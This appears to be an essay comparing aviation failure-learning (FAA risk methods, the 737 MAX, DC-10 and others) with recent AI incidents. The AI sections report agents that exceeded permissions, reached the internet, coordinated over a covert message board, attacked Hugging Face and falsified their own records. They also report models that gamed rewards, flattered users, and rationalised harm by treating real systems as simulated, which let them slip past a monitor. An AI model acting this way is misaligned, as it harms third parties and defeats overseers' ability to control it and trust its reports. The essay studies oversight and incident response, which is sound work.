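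In 1964, J. T. Duane took a more empirical approach, tracking failures of aircraft accessories during development. Duane found that the cumulative number of failures plotted against testing time is roughly a straight line when both axes are logarithmic. The expected number of failures by time t is therefore proportional to t^(1−β), where β is the growth slope and a slope of zero means no improvement. *Power law (Duane) model*, from the US standards institute NIST, gives 0.3 to 0.6 as the typical range of slopes for industrial tests aimed at improving reliability.

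In an example from NIST, a system failed eight times in a 1,500-hour test. The first three failures came at 33, 76 and 145 hours, and the last three at 811, 1,212 and 1,499 hours. The slope was 0.437, so doubling the testing time would increase the number of failures by only about 48%. If the system had kept failing at the average rate of its first 145 hours, it would have failed 31 times. That suggests engineers prevented about three-quarters of those failures, though an estimate based on three early failures is very uncertain.

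Such data alone can't show that learning caused the improvement. Failures may also become rarer because people use a system more gently or stop using the parts that break. Some data show no improvement, and *Applicability of Software Reliability Growth Models to Open Source Software* (2022) warns that the models might then give unreasonable results.

### How the FAA counts the harm before a fix

The FAA has to decide whether airlines may keep flying an aircraft with a known flaw while engineers fix it. It uses a method called TARAM, for which the FAA's *Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology (TARAM) Handbook* provides formulas and worked examples. When a flaw causes failures at a constant rate, analysts estimate the expected number of deaths without a mandatory fix by multiplying

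- the rate of the fault per flight hour
- the hours each aircraft flies per day
- the number of aircraft
- the number of days
- the chance that the fault leads to a crash or other unsafe outcome
- the share of occupants who typically die in such an outcome
- the number of occupants.

Analysts do this calculation for the remaining life of the fleet, and again for the period before the fix is in place. The second result is the expected harm during the loop.

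One of the handbook's examples is an invented airliner whose entertainment control unit contains a faulty capacitor. The capacitor had short-circuited nine times in 8.64 million flight hours, and in one of those cases it had burned through its casing. Engineers judged that one burn-through in 20 would start an uncontrolled fire, and that 90% of such fires would cause a crash. Together, these figures give about a 1 in 200 chance that a short circuit brings down the aircraft.

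The fleet would fly for another 33 years, with 335 aircraft in service on average. Over that time, the expected totals are about 8.8 more short circuits and 0.044 crashes, or roughly a 1 in 23 chance of a crash. For aircraft of this size, analysts multiply the expected crashes by the share of occupants who would die, 0.68. The result, 0.03, is above the guideline of 0.02, so the flaw would normally justify a mandatory fix.

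The manufacturer needs a year to prepare replacement parts, and airlines get two more years to install them. Some aircraft will get the part earlier than others, so the analysts count half of those two years, making the average loop time two years. In that time, the 562 aircraft now in service would have about 0.9 short circuits, and the chance of a crash is about 1 in 220. If the replacement works perfectly, it prevents 90% of the remaining expected harm.

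Two years is about 6% of 33 years, but 10% of the harm occurs in those two years because the fleet is larger now than it will be later. The same could happen with an AI model if most customers use it soon after its release. The share of use that occurs during the loop would then matter more than the share of time the loop takes up.

In this example, short circuits are far more common than crashes, so the regulator could estimate the risk from nine near misses and act before any crash.

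The FAA also has guidelines for how much risk is acceptable during the loop. Its staff should consider urgent action if an individual's chance of being killed exceeds one in a million per flight hour, and airliners should not carry passengers if that chance exceeds one in 100,000. Limits on the expected harm to the whole fleet are stricter if the fix is meant to prevent a second catastrophic accident.

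Unlike the military approach, TARAM usually treats the risk that remains after a fix as negligible, which amounts to setting q close to 1. It also counts time only from when a review board decides that a mandatory fix is necessary, so it leaves out earlier time spent investigating.

The results depend on inputs that are sometimes little more than educated guesses, such as the one in 20 chance of a fire. The National Academies' *Evaluation of the Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology* (2022) warned that ignoring uncertainty in the failure rate could mislead decision-makers. The method can still show a clear danger. In 2018, it projected 15.4 crashes over the life of the Boeing 737 MAX fleet without a fix, according to The Columbian's *Independent report recommends changes after FAA's faulty 737 MAX risk assessment*.

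### When failures are not evenly spaced

Real failures often come in bursts, so the total period T can be very misleading. Suppose 60 of the hundred failures come on the first day and the other 40 are spread over the next 100 weeks. With the same four-week loop and q = 0.8, about 69 of the hundred happen. If the burst comes on the last day instead, about 22 happen, because people have already learned from the scattered failures and put a fix in place. T is the same in both cases, but the number of failures that happen depends on how many come before the fix.

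The failure rate may also change gradually. Parts that wear out rarely fail at first, then fail more often as they age. The FAA handbook models fatigue in aluminium with a curve on which the number of failures at first grows with about the fourth power of age. If a hundred failures followed that pattern over 100 weeks, starting with new parts, the first would come in week 32 and only one more would be likely before the fix. About 21 would happen in total, slightly fewer than with even spacing.

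Flaws are worse when they cause most of their failures early. If the number of failures grew with the square root of time, 20 of about 36 failures would happen in the first four weeks. This pattern may be more relevant to an AI model that thousands of companies start using in its first month, since many of them will encounter the same trigger soon after they switch.

### When fix quality is not fixed

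An average q of 0.8 can describe a fix that reliably stops 80% of later failures, or one that has an 80% chance of stopping all of them and a 20% chance of stopping none. In the 100-week case, both lead to 24 failures on average, but the second leads to either five or a hundred. If the second fix doesn't work, it offers no protection against a burst.

A fix may also work only under the conditions in which it was tested. The National Academies describe a system that engineers test and fix at low temperatures. When the engineers next test it at high temperatures, it may be less reliable than before, even though it has fewer ways to fail. Similarly, a developer could teach an AI model to handle blank dates, and the fix would look perfect until the model received a date in the wrong format and deleted tables again.

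On the other hand, the formula ignores that people can use later failures to improve an imperfect fix. In the 100-week case, the 19 failures that get past the fix arrive about once every five weeks. If the first of them starts another four-week loop, and the second fix stops 80% of the failures that remain, the total falls from 24 to about 10. Spreading failures out can therefore prevent considerably more harm than a single loop suggests.

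The quality of a fix also depends on how long people spend on it. Suppose developers can have a crude fix with q = 0.5 in two weeks, or a better one with q = 0.8 in four. If the failures are spread over 100 weeks, the better fix prevents 76 of them and the crude one about 49. If they are spread over six weeks, the crude fix prevents 33 and the better one only 26. Developers can often do both by restricting what the model is allowed to do, then repairing the flaw before they lift the restriction.

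## How quickly do AI developers find and fix a flaw?

AI developers have taken between two days and seven months to notice serious faults in their models or in how they ran them. Once they noticed, they could often stop the harm within a day or two, because a developer usually controls the servers that run its models and can change every copy at once. Finding the cause has taken longer, and some first fixes left the main flaw in place.

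### Product faults took days or weeks

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and made it sycophantic. The model flattered users and endorsed their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. According to *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025), the company finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April and by Sunday had concluded from user feedback and other signals that something was wrong. That night engineers changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The detection lag and the loop time were therefore about two days each.

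Engineers could restore the old version before they knew the cause, just as airlines could go back to earlier software on the A320. OpenAI later suspected that several changes had together caused the flaw, including a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Its pre-release tests had looked good, though some expert testers had felt the model's behaviour was slightly off.

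Hundreds of millions of people used ChatGPT each week, so many could have encountered the flaw in those four days. But the sycophantic answers would have continued for as long as the update stayed in use, so responding within four days still prevented most of them.

Anthropic needed much longer to deal with three bugs that made its Claude models' answers worse in August and September 2025. According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), the earliest bug began on 5 August and sent 0.8% of requests for one model to the wrong kind of server. A routine change on 29 August to the way servers shared the work increased that share, which reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. Engineers introduced a fix on 4 September and finished installing it on Anthropic's own platform on 16 September, six weeks after the bug began. The other two bugs began in late August, and engineers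 removed them in stages between 2 and 12 September.

Users had complained since early August, but Anthropic could not at first distinguish their complaints from the usual variation in feedback. Its tests missed the problem partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the conversations in which users had seen errors. One of the bugs had been hidden by a workaround that engineers added in December 2024. They removed the workaround in August because they believed they had fixed the root cause, and this exposed the deeper bug.

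Most of the difference between four days and six weeks was in how long each flaw took to detect. Many users notice flattery at once, but an occasional bad answer looks like bad luck.

Developers can also catch a flaw before customers have the model. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a case from February 2026. A model in training had started writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code, even on tasks that mentioned no reviewer. It was also gaming a reward meant to encourage honesty by adding excessive disclaimers. Engineers discarded three days of training, changed the tasks that had taught the model these habits, and resumed from an earlier version.

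By spring, Anthropic was producing training tasks faster than it could vet them, and in April it froze changes to them for about a month. During the freeze, it flagged more than 10% of the tasks for problems such as being broken or rewarding cheating. Automated monitors had caught some flawed tasks earlier, but human reviewers had dismissed the warnings as false alarms. Faster monitoring would not have led to earlier fixes in those cases, because the reviewers already had the warnings.

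### OpenAI had weeks of warning

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. The test, ExploitGym, measures how well a model can exploit security weaknesses in software. OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability and relied on isolation to keep the agents off the internet. OpenAI's technical report on the incident gives the following dates.

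| Date (2026) | What the agents did | What OpenAI's staff did |
|---|---|---|
| 12–13 May | Left notes for one another in a shared software service, which became a message board | Did not notice |
| 26 May | Reached the internet without permission | Around this date, one team saw an agent using the board and cases of forbidden internet access |
| 26–27 June | Gained administrator control of the shared service | Investigated an alert, traced it to ExploitGym, and let the run continue |
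| 4–6 July | Overloaded the service until it failed | Took it offline, rebuilt it and blocked the known weakness |
| 7–8 July | Reached the internet again and created a new message board | Resumed cybersecurity tests on 7 July |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | Did not notice |
| 19–20 July | Attacked OpenAI's own research systems | Investigated an alert, stopped the test, and made the connection to Hugging Face |

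The team made its observation around 26 May, more than six weeks before the break-in, and the alert came on 27 June, two weeks before it. Responders to that alert worked out that agents were using the shared service as a message board, but the on-call staff advised that nobody needed to stop the run. When the service failed a week later, the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the board or understand why it mattered. OpenAI acknowledges that, with hindsight, some of the early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

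The fixes of 5 and 6 July closed a real weakness but did not change the agents' tendency to look for forbidden ways round a task they could not solve, and the test still contained many such tasks. About 47 hours after the rebuilt service came online, agents reached the internet by another route. The fix quality was therefore high for that weakness and close to zero for the flaw that led to the attack. Engineers made a similar mistake with the Comet, when flights resumed after modifications that left the cabin windows unchanged.

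The delay also gave the flaw time to get worse. OpenAI later had AI systems review the records of the training runs behind the model that did most of the damage. In one run, agents increasingly probed their surroundings beyond what the task allowed as training went on. Serious cases of unauthorised information-sharing between agents also rose sharply. Training had sometimes rewarded agents for solving tasks in forbidden ways, which made them more likely to do it again. Some of the agents in the July test came from a model that OpenAI had trained while the first message board was active.

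In AI training, one agent's successful cheating can make every later copy of the model more likely to cheat. A crack in an aircraft grows with each flight, but it does not make other aircraft worse. The argument for spreading failures out usually assumes that a flaw stays the same until someone fixes it. If the flaw spreads through training instead, extra time can increase the eventual harm unless people use that time to fix it.

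### The attack was over before OpenAI noticed

Wijk and Cotra from METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, investigated how the agents behaved. They report in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents from 7 July onwards. About 1,200 of them had used the main message board by 13 July, and together they sent more than 70,000 messages and files. Roughly 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an unreleased research model. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also sells, though here it lacked some of its usual safeguards.

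Three hours after the board's first message, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. Early on 11 July, one agent found a way to extract data from Hugging Face, and another repeated the method and shared it. At that point, about 20% of the agents on the board were taking part in the attack. Within hours the share passed 90%, as hundreds of agents dropped other projects to join and newcomers joined very quickly after finding the board. About 700 agents took part in all.

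OpenAI did not stop the agents. At about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, many of them stopped running at the same time, including all 11 that investigators identified as the main coordinators. The investigators think an unrelated process probably shut them down. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July, two days after the break-in began.

Hugging Face announced on 16 July that someone had broken in. OpenAI contacted it the next day, but as a customer asking whether OpenAI's data was safe. OpenAI's alert came on 19 July, eight days after the break-in began and six days after it ended, and concerned activity inside OpenAI's own systems. The two companies didn't find out until 20 July that they were probably investigating the same incident.

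The attack was therefore effectively simultaneous, since all of it happened within OpenAI's detection lag, before the company could learn from any part of it. That lag was much longer than the response time. On 19 July, responders began stopping the tests about five and a half hours after the alert. If an alert had come with the first successful extraction of data, at 04:38 on 11 July, an equally fast response would have begun stopping the tests shortly after 10:00, six hours before the agents first ran their own commands on Hugging Face's servers.

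OpenAI has since expanded its monitoring of agents' written reasoning and actions. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a monitor detecting worrying activity. For the most severe alerts, staff should pause the activity if they cannot show within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI says this monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. That is plausible, but the incident is an easy test because engineers designed the new system with it in mind. The alert of 27 June also shows that a person can receive a warning and decide to carry on.

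### Why did so many agents fail together?

The agents shared a flaw because nearly all of them ran on the same model. The shared flaw alone cannot explain the attack, since most of the tens of thousands of agents in the test never used the message board.

Impossible tasks were the most important trigger for using the board. In ExploitGym, an agent must break into a program by using one specified weakness, and in many cases that weakness does not allow it. According to OpenAI, 198 of the test's 898 tasks have never been solved by any model. These tasks make up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Agents were also more likely to use the board if OpenAI let them reason for longer.

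The shared software service then connected agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart. An agent looking for a way to cheat could see traces of others doing the same. The agents soon worked out answers that would have passed, but they assumed that an automated scorer would also check how they had obtained those answers. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how this scorer worked. OpenAI had not set up such a check, so the attack could not have achieved its purpose.

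Agents also copied one another. Many wrote in their reasoning that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task, and some raised ethical objections, but these concerns rarely changed what they did. One agent acknowledged that the attack was out of scope and then went ahead, justifying it with "task impossible, peers doing it." Wijk and colleagues found only three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human, and no agent did. Among 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour, 97 showed an interest in the scorer, 25 were following another agent's assignment or a division of labour, and 21 wanted to help their peers. An AI model made these classifications, and the investigators had little time to check them.

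It is hard to tell how much imitation contributed. Anderson, in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, notes that most agents on the board had found the board because they were already looking for ways to cheat, so they may have been unusually willing to follow others. But their tasks were just as impossible on 10 July as on 11 July, so the tasks cannot explain why participation jumped from 20% to over 90%. The difference on 11 July was that one agent had found a method and others could read about it. Those readers needed the board whether they were imitating their peers or taking an opportunity.

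Anderson distinguishes two ways such behaviour could spread. One agent can influence another directly, or many agents can encounter the same harmful material in a shared environment, such as a company's code or a popular website. A shared environment could trigger failures in agents that never communicate, so cutting the links between agents would remove only some of the danger.

When agents can communicate, failures can follow each other quickly, leaving people much less time to learn from each one. When one Comet broke up, the others did not become more likely to break up the next day. On the message board, one success led hundreds of agents to try the same thing within hours. Failures came fastest just after the first one, when people most needed time to respond.

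Like OpenAI's models, Anthropic's have coordinated without permission. In tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, instances of Claude Mythos 5 used public code repositories to coordinate with agents in other test runs, according to Anderson. OpenAI suspects that training its models to work in teams contributed to their behaviour. Anderson thinks Anthropic probably trains its models in a similar way, though the company has not confirmed this.

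### Anthropic found incidents that were months old

OpenAI's announcement on 21 July led Anthropic to check its own cybersecurity tests. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), staff began reviewing 141,006 test runs on 23 July and stopped all such tests the same day. On 24 July they identified three incidents, the earliest from April, in which Claude models had broken into the real systems of other organisations. Anthropic reached two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed the break-in.

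Once Anthropic looked, it took a day to find failures that had gone unnoticed for up to three months. The records had been there all along, but Anthropic had generally run automated reviews on only a sample of test transcripts. Aviation regulators routinely act on one another's findings, and in this case OpenAI's public account of the Hugging Face attack helped Anthropic discover its own failures. If OpenAI had kept the attack quiet, Anthropic might have gone on running the same tests.

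In all three incidents, Anthropic had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the outside company that built the tests had left internet access open. One model published a harmful software package in a public registry. The registry's own security software removed it after about an hour, but 15 real systems had already downloaded and run it. Automated checks can thus have a loop time of about an hour, which was still too slow to protect those systems.

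The initial search missed some transcripts. In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. It then searched about 481 million transcripts from a much wider range of work. An automated first stage picked out 9.2 million for Claude to review, and that review turned up no other incident of similar or greater severity.

All four incidents happened in tests built by the same partner, in which a misconfiguration had left internet access open. The failures were separate and spread over months, and each involved one or more copies of Claude working alone, so the conditions for learning between them were almost ideal. If Anthropic had noticed the January incident within a few weeks and checked its partner's other tests, it could probably have prevented the other three. It learned nothing in the months between incidents because nobody knew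 the first failure had happened.

Anthropic also changed its mind about the cause. In July it described the incidents as closer to operational failures than to failures of the models, because the models had said they believed they were in a simulation. After more detailed experiments, it concluded that Claude had interpreted the evidence in ways that justified continuing. When researchers replayed parts of the Mythos 5 incident with stronger hints that the environment was real, the model more readily admitted that it might be doing harm, but it mostly continued, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. A fix based on the July explanation would have closed the internet connection without addressing the models' recklessness.

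Anthropic made several changes:

- It paused cybersecurity tests of unreleased models, as well as some riskier training, while it added safeguards.
- It introduced monitoring that blocks an attempt to escape a test before the action runs, ends the task, and alerts a person.
- It asked outside testers to keep the internet closed by default, check this before every test, and make sure that each task is solvable.
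- It asked them to tell models what they must not do, because a statement such as "You do not have internet access" may turn out to be false.

There is some evidence on how well such measures work. In a simulation based on the Mythos 5 incident, that model took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. If the newer models count as a fix, the fix prevents a little over 60% of failures, slightly below the 70% typical of fixes in industry and government systems. The comparison is rough because the newer models differ from Mythos 5 in many ways and always said they thought the environment was simulated. OpenAI reports a much larger effect from the instructions and software that surround its commercial models, which cut attempts to compromise infrastructure by a factor of more than 100 in its tests.

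Monitoring can also miss incidents. Anthropic found that its live blocking reliably catches these behaviours, but that a separate system for reviewing transcripts afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 incident. Claude's reasoning had led this system, too, to treat the environment as simulated.

### How far apart would failures need to be?

These cases suggest how long a period failures would have to be spread over for developers to prevent most of them. By the earlier formula, developers prevent about 90% of many failures if the failures are spread over ten times the combined detection lag and loop time, assuming that somebody recognises the first failure and the fix is perfect.

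| Case | Time until someone noticed | Time from then until a stop or fix | Spread needed to prevent about 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o sycophancy | 2 days | 2 days | 6 weeks |
| Anthropic's server bug of August 2025 | over 3 weeks | under 3 weeks | 14 months |
| Attack on Hugging Face | 8 days | about 1 day | 3 months |
| Anthropic's incident of January 2026 | about 7 months | already stopped | about 5 years |

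For the last case, the estimate uses six months, the approximate time between the January failure and July, when Anthropic stopped its tests because of other incidents. The five-year figure has little practical use, because developers replace their models far more often than that. By the time Anthropic found the incident, it had released several newer models, so the lesson could help only those models and their successors.

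The table covers only faults that somebody eventually found and made public, so typical delays may well be longer. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions. Eighteen came from METR's own tests, 24 from public documents, and only two from companies, which shared them anonymously. METR believes routine monitoring could have caught all 44, but METR cannot rule out much worse incidents that companies missed or did not report.

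### An outside inquiry on the company's terms

The investigation by METR and Redwood Research is the closest AI has come to an independent accident inquiry. The three investigators agreed terms with OpenAI on 29 July, spent six days on its premises over three visits, and published on 26 August. The NTSB's visits to accident sites are about as short, but it then works on its report for a year or more.

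The two kinds of inquiry differ more in scope. OpenAI and the outside investigators agreed on seven questions about what the agents did and how they reasoned. The investigators did not examine how the behaviour arose in training, whether safeguards had worked, how OpenAI had handled the earlier warnings, or whether its planned fixes were adequate. Aviation inquiries exist largely to answer such questions. OpenAI's report covers many of them, but the investigators had no mandate to check it.

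OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the investigators' report. Wijk and colleagues state that, except where they say so, it removed nothing important to their conclusions. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. They also acknowledge that the risk of discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in future affected some of their judgment calls. The NTSB does not face that risk because it does not need an airline's invitation to investigate.

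More time and data clearly helped the investigators. OpenAI originally planned a single two-day visit, which they began with about 80 transcripts. By the third visit they had about 1,300, covering over 90% of the activity on the board. They did not learn until then that agents had falsified parts of their own records, in at least 7% of the transcripts. The falsifications they found were small and obvious tests, but investigators do not face this problem with flight recorders.

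The investigators had so much material that they had to rely on AI for much of the analysis. They used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. They caught it making errors and sometimes adopting the attackers' point of view, and they could not rule out that it had misled them. A model from another developer would have been a useful check, although different models share some errors.

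Anthropic has promised METR broader access to investigate the company's four incidents. Anthropic says the agreement covers transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and lets employees share confidential information. It runs for eight weeks and can be extended if both sides agree.

The terms of other recent reviews varied widely. Anthropic had the right to veto *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) or remove any part of it, but did neither. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions, but other developers and researchers cannot check them against that evidence.

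### Reporting duties are narrow

The EU's AI Act requires companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents and possible corrective measures to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay. A voluntary code of practice adds deadlines, including five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the Act's requirements, demand information and evaluate models itself. However, the Act largely exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, so how far it applies to an unreleased research model is debatable.

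Since January 2026, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act has required large developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. But a loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. The attack on Hugging Face injured nobody, so it does not count on that basis. It might count under a separate provision on models that deceive their developers, if there is evidence that the deception materially raised the risk of catastrophe.

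Neither law requires an independent investigation after an incident or a published report on its causes. The laws also have no equivalent of the airworthiness directive, which would require every developer with the same flaw to fix it by a set date. Most near misses fall outside the laws' requirements too. OpenAI's observation in May and its alert in June involved no harm to anyone, yet other developers could have learned the most from those reports.

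The accounts by OpenAI, Anthropic and METR describe no comparable break-in that began after August 2026. This is only weak evidence that the fixes are working, because if a September break-in took as long to discover as Anthropic's January incident, nobody would know about it until April 2027.

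## Do organisations learn when they have the time?

Time between failures protects people only if somebody uses it. OpenAI had more than six weeks between the first sign of its agents' message board and the attack on Hugging Face, but its staff let the tests continue. Even the aviation industry has sometimes wasted this time. Boeing and the FAA had 132 days between the two crashes of the 737 MAX. They identified the flaw soon after the first but let the aircraft keep flying.

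### The 737 MAX kept flying

The MAX entered passenger service in May 2017 with larger engines than earlier 737s. To offset their effect on handling, Boeing added software called MCAS, which relied on a single sensor and pushed the nose down when that sensor indicated that the wings were meeting the air at too steep an angle. If the sensor was faulty, MCAS could push the nose down in normal flight, and again each time the pilots corrected it. Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manual.

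A Lion Air crew encountered this fault on 28 October 2018 on a flight to Jakarta. A third pilot riding in the cockpit helped them switch off the motor that MCAS was driving, and they landed safely. The next morning a different crew took off in the same aircraft and crashed into the Java Sea 13 minutes later, killing all 189 people on board.

FlightGlobal reported that the FAA issued an airworthiness directive on 7 November reminding pilots how to respond if the aircraft pitched down without a command. The FAA did not mention MCAS in the directive, as Aerospace America pointed out, though Boeing described the software to airlines a few days later. According to the House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), the FAA had already decided that the permanent fix would be a change to MCAS. It had taken nine days to notice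 the failure and find the flaw.

On 3 December FAA staff used TARAM, the agency's method for projecting crashes from a known flaw, to estimate the risk that remained with the directive in force. They projected more than 15 fatal crashes and over 2,900 deaths during the fleet's life if Boeing did not change MCAS.

The projection is a weaker case for grounding the aircraft than it sounds, because it covered 30 years of flying by 4,800 aircraft, most of which Boeing had not yet built. It works out to about one crash per 9,400 aircraft-years. The FAA expected a fix by July 2019. If 387 aircraft, the number in service by March, flew for the seven months until July, the chance of another crash in that time would be about 1 in 40. On the FAA's assumptions, most of the danger lay in the distant future, which left time for a fix.

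The FAA wrongly assumed that 99 pilots in 100 would respond correctly when MCAS misfired. By then, two crews had faced the fault and one had crashed. If the FAA's figure had been right, the chance of at least one crash in two attempts would have been only 2%. Two crews are far too few to estimate a rate, but if half of all crews failed to recover, the same calculation would give 1.2 expected crashes before July.

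Boeing had further evidence from 2012, when one of its test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond to an MCAS failure in a simulator and described the result as catastrophic. In its guidance, the FAA expects pilots to react in four seconds. Boeing recorded the test in at least six internal documents, but the committee found no evidence that it told the FAA or its customers.

People also disagreed about what had caused the crash. The FAA's head of aviation safety, Ali Bahrami, told the committee that pilots are part of the system and that the FAA relies on them to do certain things. In February 2019, FAA officials briefing members of Congress put most of the blame on the Lion Air pilots and called the accident a "one-off". Boeing and the FAA each reviewed the approval of MCAS and concluded that Boeing had broken no rules, which may have been true even though the aircraft was unsafe.

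Boeing also thought a repair was close. On 27 November one of its officials told American Airlines pilots that the software changes might take about six weeks. Meanwhile the company delivered nearly 150 more aircraft. It had sold the MAX partly on the promise that pilots of older 737s would need little retraining, and in January it proposed that they need only read written material about MCAS. The FAA agreed on 1 March to evaluate the proposal, with reservations.

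Nine days later an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa, killing all 157 people on board. By 12 March, China, Britain, France, Germany and others had grounded the aircraft. That evening the FAA still saw no basis for doing so. It grounded the MAX the next day, after Boeing showed that the two flights had followed similar paths and that a part from the wreckage was in a position consistent with MCAS being active. The FAA did not let the MAX carry passengers again until November 2020, so the loop Boeing had expected to finish in weeks took two years.

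The committee's Democratic staff wrote its report, and the FAA disputes their reading of the projection. In Roll Call's *FAA review predicted fatalities after first Boeing 737 Max crash* (2019), the agency said it had used the analysis to validate its directive. Boeing acknowledged "many hard lessons" and put more than 375,000 hours of engineering and testing into the revised design, according to Insurance Journal's *House Report Slams FAA, Boeing for ‘Horrific Culmination’ of Failures* (2020). Some learning did happen before March 2019, since engineers were already redesigning MCAS. But passengers remained exposed while they worked, with little protection beyond a reminder to pilots. Grounding the fleet in November would have prevented the second crash, and the FAA already knew enough to do it.

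### The DC-10 had a clear warning and a weak fix

On 12 June 1972, the rear cargo door of an American Airlines DC-10 blew open near Windsor, Ontario. Air rushed out of the hold, and the higher pressure in the cabin pushed down part of the floor, which damaged the control cables beneath it. The pilots landed in Detroit, and all 67 people on board survived.

Investigators soon found the cause. A baggage handler had forced the door's handle shut although the latches had not closed properly. The NTSB recommended a lock that staff could not force in this way, and vents to equalise the pressure above and below the floor. FAA staff drafted a compulsory directive, but the head of the agency agreed with the manufacturer, McDonnell Douglas, to rely instead on voluntary instructions to airlines.

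Two weeks after the incident, Dan Applegate, an engineer at the fuselage subcontractor Convair, wrote in an internal memo that more cargo doors would inevitably come open and that this would usually destroy the aircraft. Convair's managers did not press the point with McDonnell Douglas, partly because they feared Convair would have to pay for the changes.

On 3 March 1974 a Turkish Airlines DC-10 lost the same door shortly after leaving Paris. The floor collapsed, the pilots lost control, and all 346 people on board died. McDonnell Douglas had recorded that its workers modified this door before delivery, but the workers had left out a plate that would have made the handle much harder to force. They had fitted a small window for checking the locking pins, with instructions in English and Turkish, but the baggage handler in Paris could read neither language.

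The delay here was almost 21 months, several times as long as for the MAX, and the flaw was much better understood. Investigators had seen nearly the whole sequence at Windsor, including the floor collapse. A compulsory and properly inspected modification might have had a fix quality close to 1, but the fix quality on the aircraft that crashed was zero. The FAA made the door changes compulsory after the Paris crash, and in 1975 it ordered stronger or better-vented floors for wide-body airliners.

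### Lucky escapes look like successes

People may have reacted so mildly to the Windsor incident because the aircraft landed. Tinsley, a management researcher at Georgetown University, argues that many and perhaps most man-made disasters follow near misses from which organisations could have learned. Poor leadership is sometimes to blame when organisations fail to learn, but Tinsley thinks more basic psychology also contributes.

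In *How near-misses influence decision making under risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) ran experiments with students and with NASA employees and contractors. Participants rated a project manager whose decisions had led to a success, a near miss or a failure. Ratings were about as high for the near miss as for the success, but differed significantly for the failure. In further experiments, people who knew about earlier near misses chose a riskier option than people who did not.

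Surviving a near miss can be evidence that a system is sturdier than people feared, so greater confidence is not always a mistake. But the participants felt safer without necessarily thinking that failure had become less likely, which is hard to defend as a reasonable response to evidence.

In 2002 a piece of foam insulation broke off during the launch of the space shuttle Atlantis and damaged one of its booster rockets. The mission succeeded, and NASA did little to follow up on the incident, according to the University of Colorado Denver's *Business School researcher finds organizations learn more from failure than success* (2010). In January 2003 foam struck the shuttle Columbia during its launch, and Columbia later broke up with seven people on board. This time investigators conducted more than 200 interviews and recommended 29 changes. Investigators could have studied the loose foam just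 as well a few months earlier, after the Atlantis launch.

Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012), in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, found that people take fewer precautions after a near miss if they see it as a disaster that did not happen, and more if they see it as a disaster that almost happened.

Airlines learn from some near misses. Georgetown University describes a study by Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley of airline data from 1990 to 2007. It found that airlines improved after the kinds of near miss that people already associated with accidents, but not after those without such obvious signs of danger.

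That is discouraging for new technologies, because people have no record of accidents to compare a strange event with. In May 2026 nobody had seen a message board lead to an attack by hundreds of AI agents, which may help explain why OpenAI's staff let the tests continue. A developer that sees a similar board today has a precedent, so it should be more likely to act.

### Disputed causes, slow harms and lessons that go stale

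Sometimes people take a failure seriously but cannot agree on its cause. In 1991 a Boeing 737 crashed at Colorado Springs, killing 25 people, and the NTSB closed its investigation the following year without finding a cause. Without a known cause there was no fix to apply, and in 1994, three and a half years after the first crash, another 737 crashed near Pittsburgh, killing 132. Boeing suspected that a pilot had misused the rudder. In 1999, after a long series of tests, the NTSB concluded that the rudder had most likely moved opposite to the pilot's command, and it later attributed the Colorado Springs crash to the same flaw.

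A fix may also fail to spread from one company to another. Haunschild and Sullivan (2002) recall in *Learning from Complexity* that in 1995 British Airways had recommended changes to Concorde's water deflector, a part of the landing gear. Air France had not made them when one of its Concordes crashed in 2000.

Other harms take so long to appear that the time to learn from them has passed before anyone notices them. From the 1940s doctors gave pregnant women a synthetic hormone, DES, to prevent miscarriage. In 1971 researchers linked it to a rare vaginal cancer in some of the daughters, who were by then teenagers or young women. Millions of mothers and children had been exposed. Doctors had an earlier reason to stop, because a large trial in 1953 found that DES did not prevent miscarriages, but many went on prescribing it for another 18 years.

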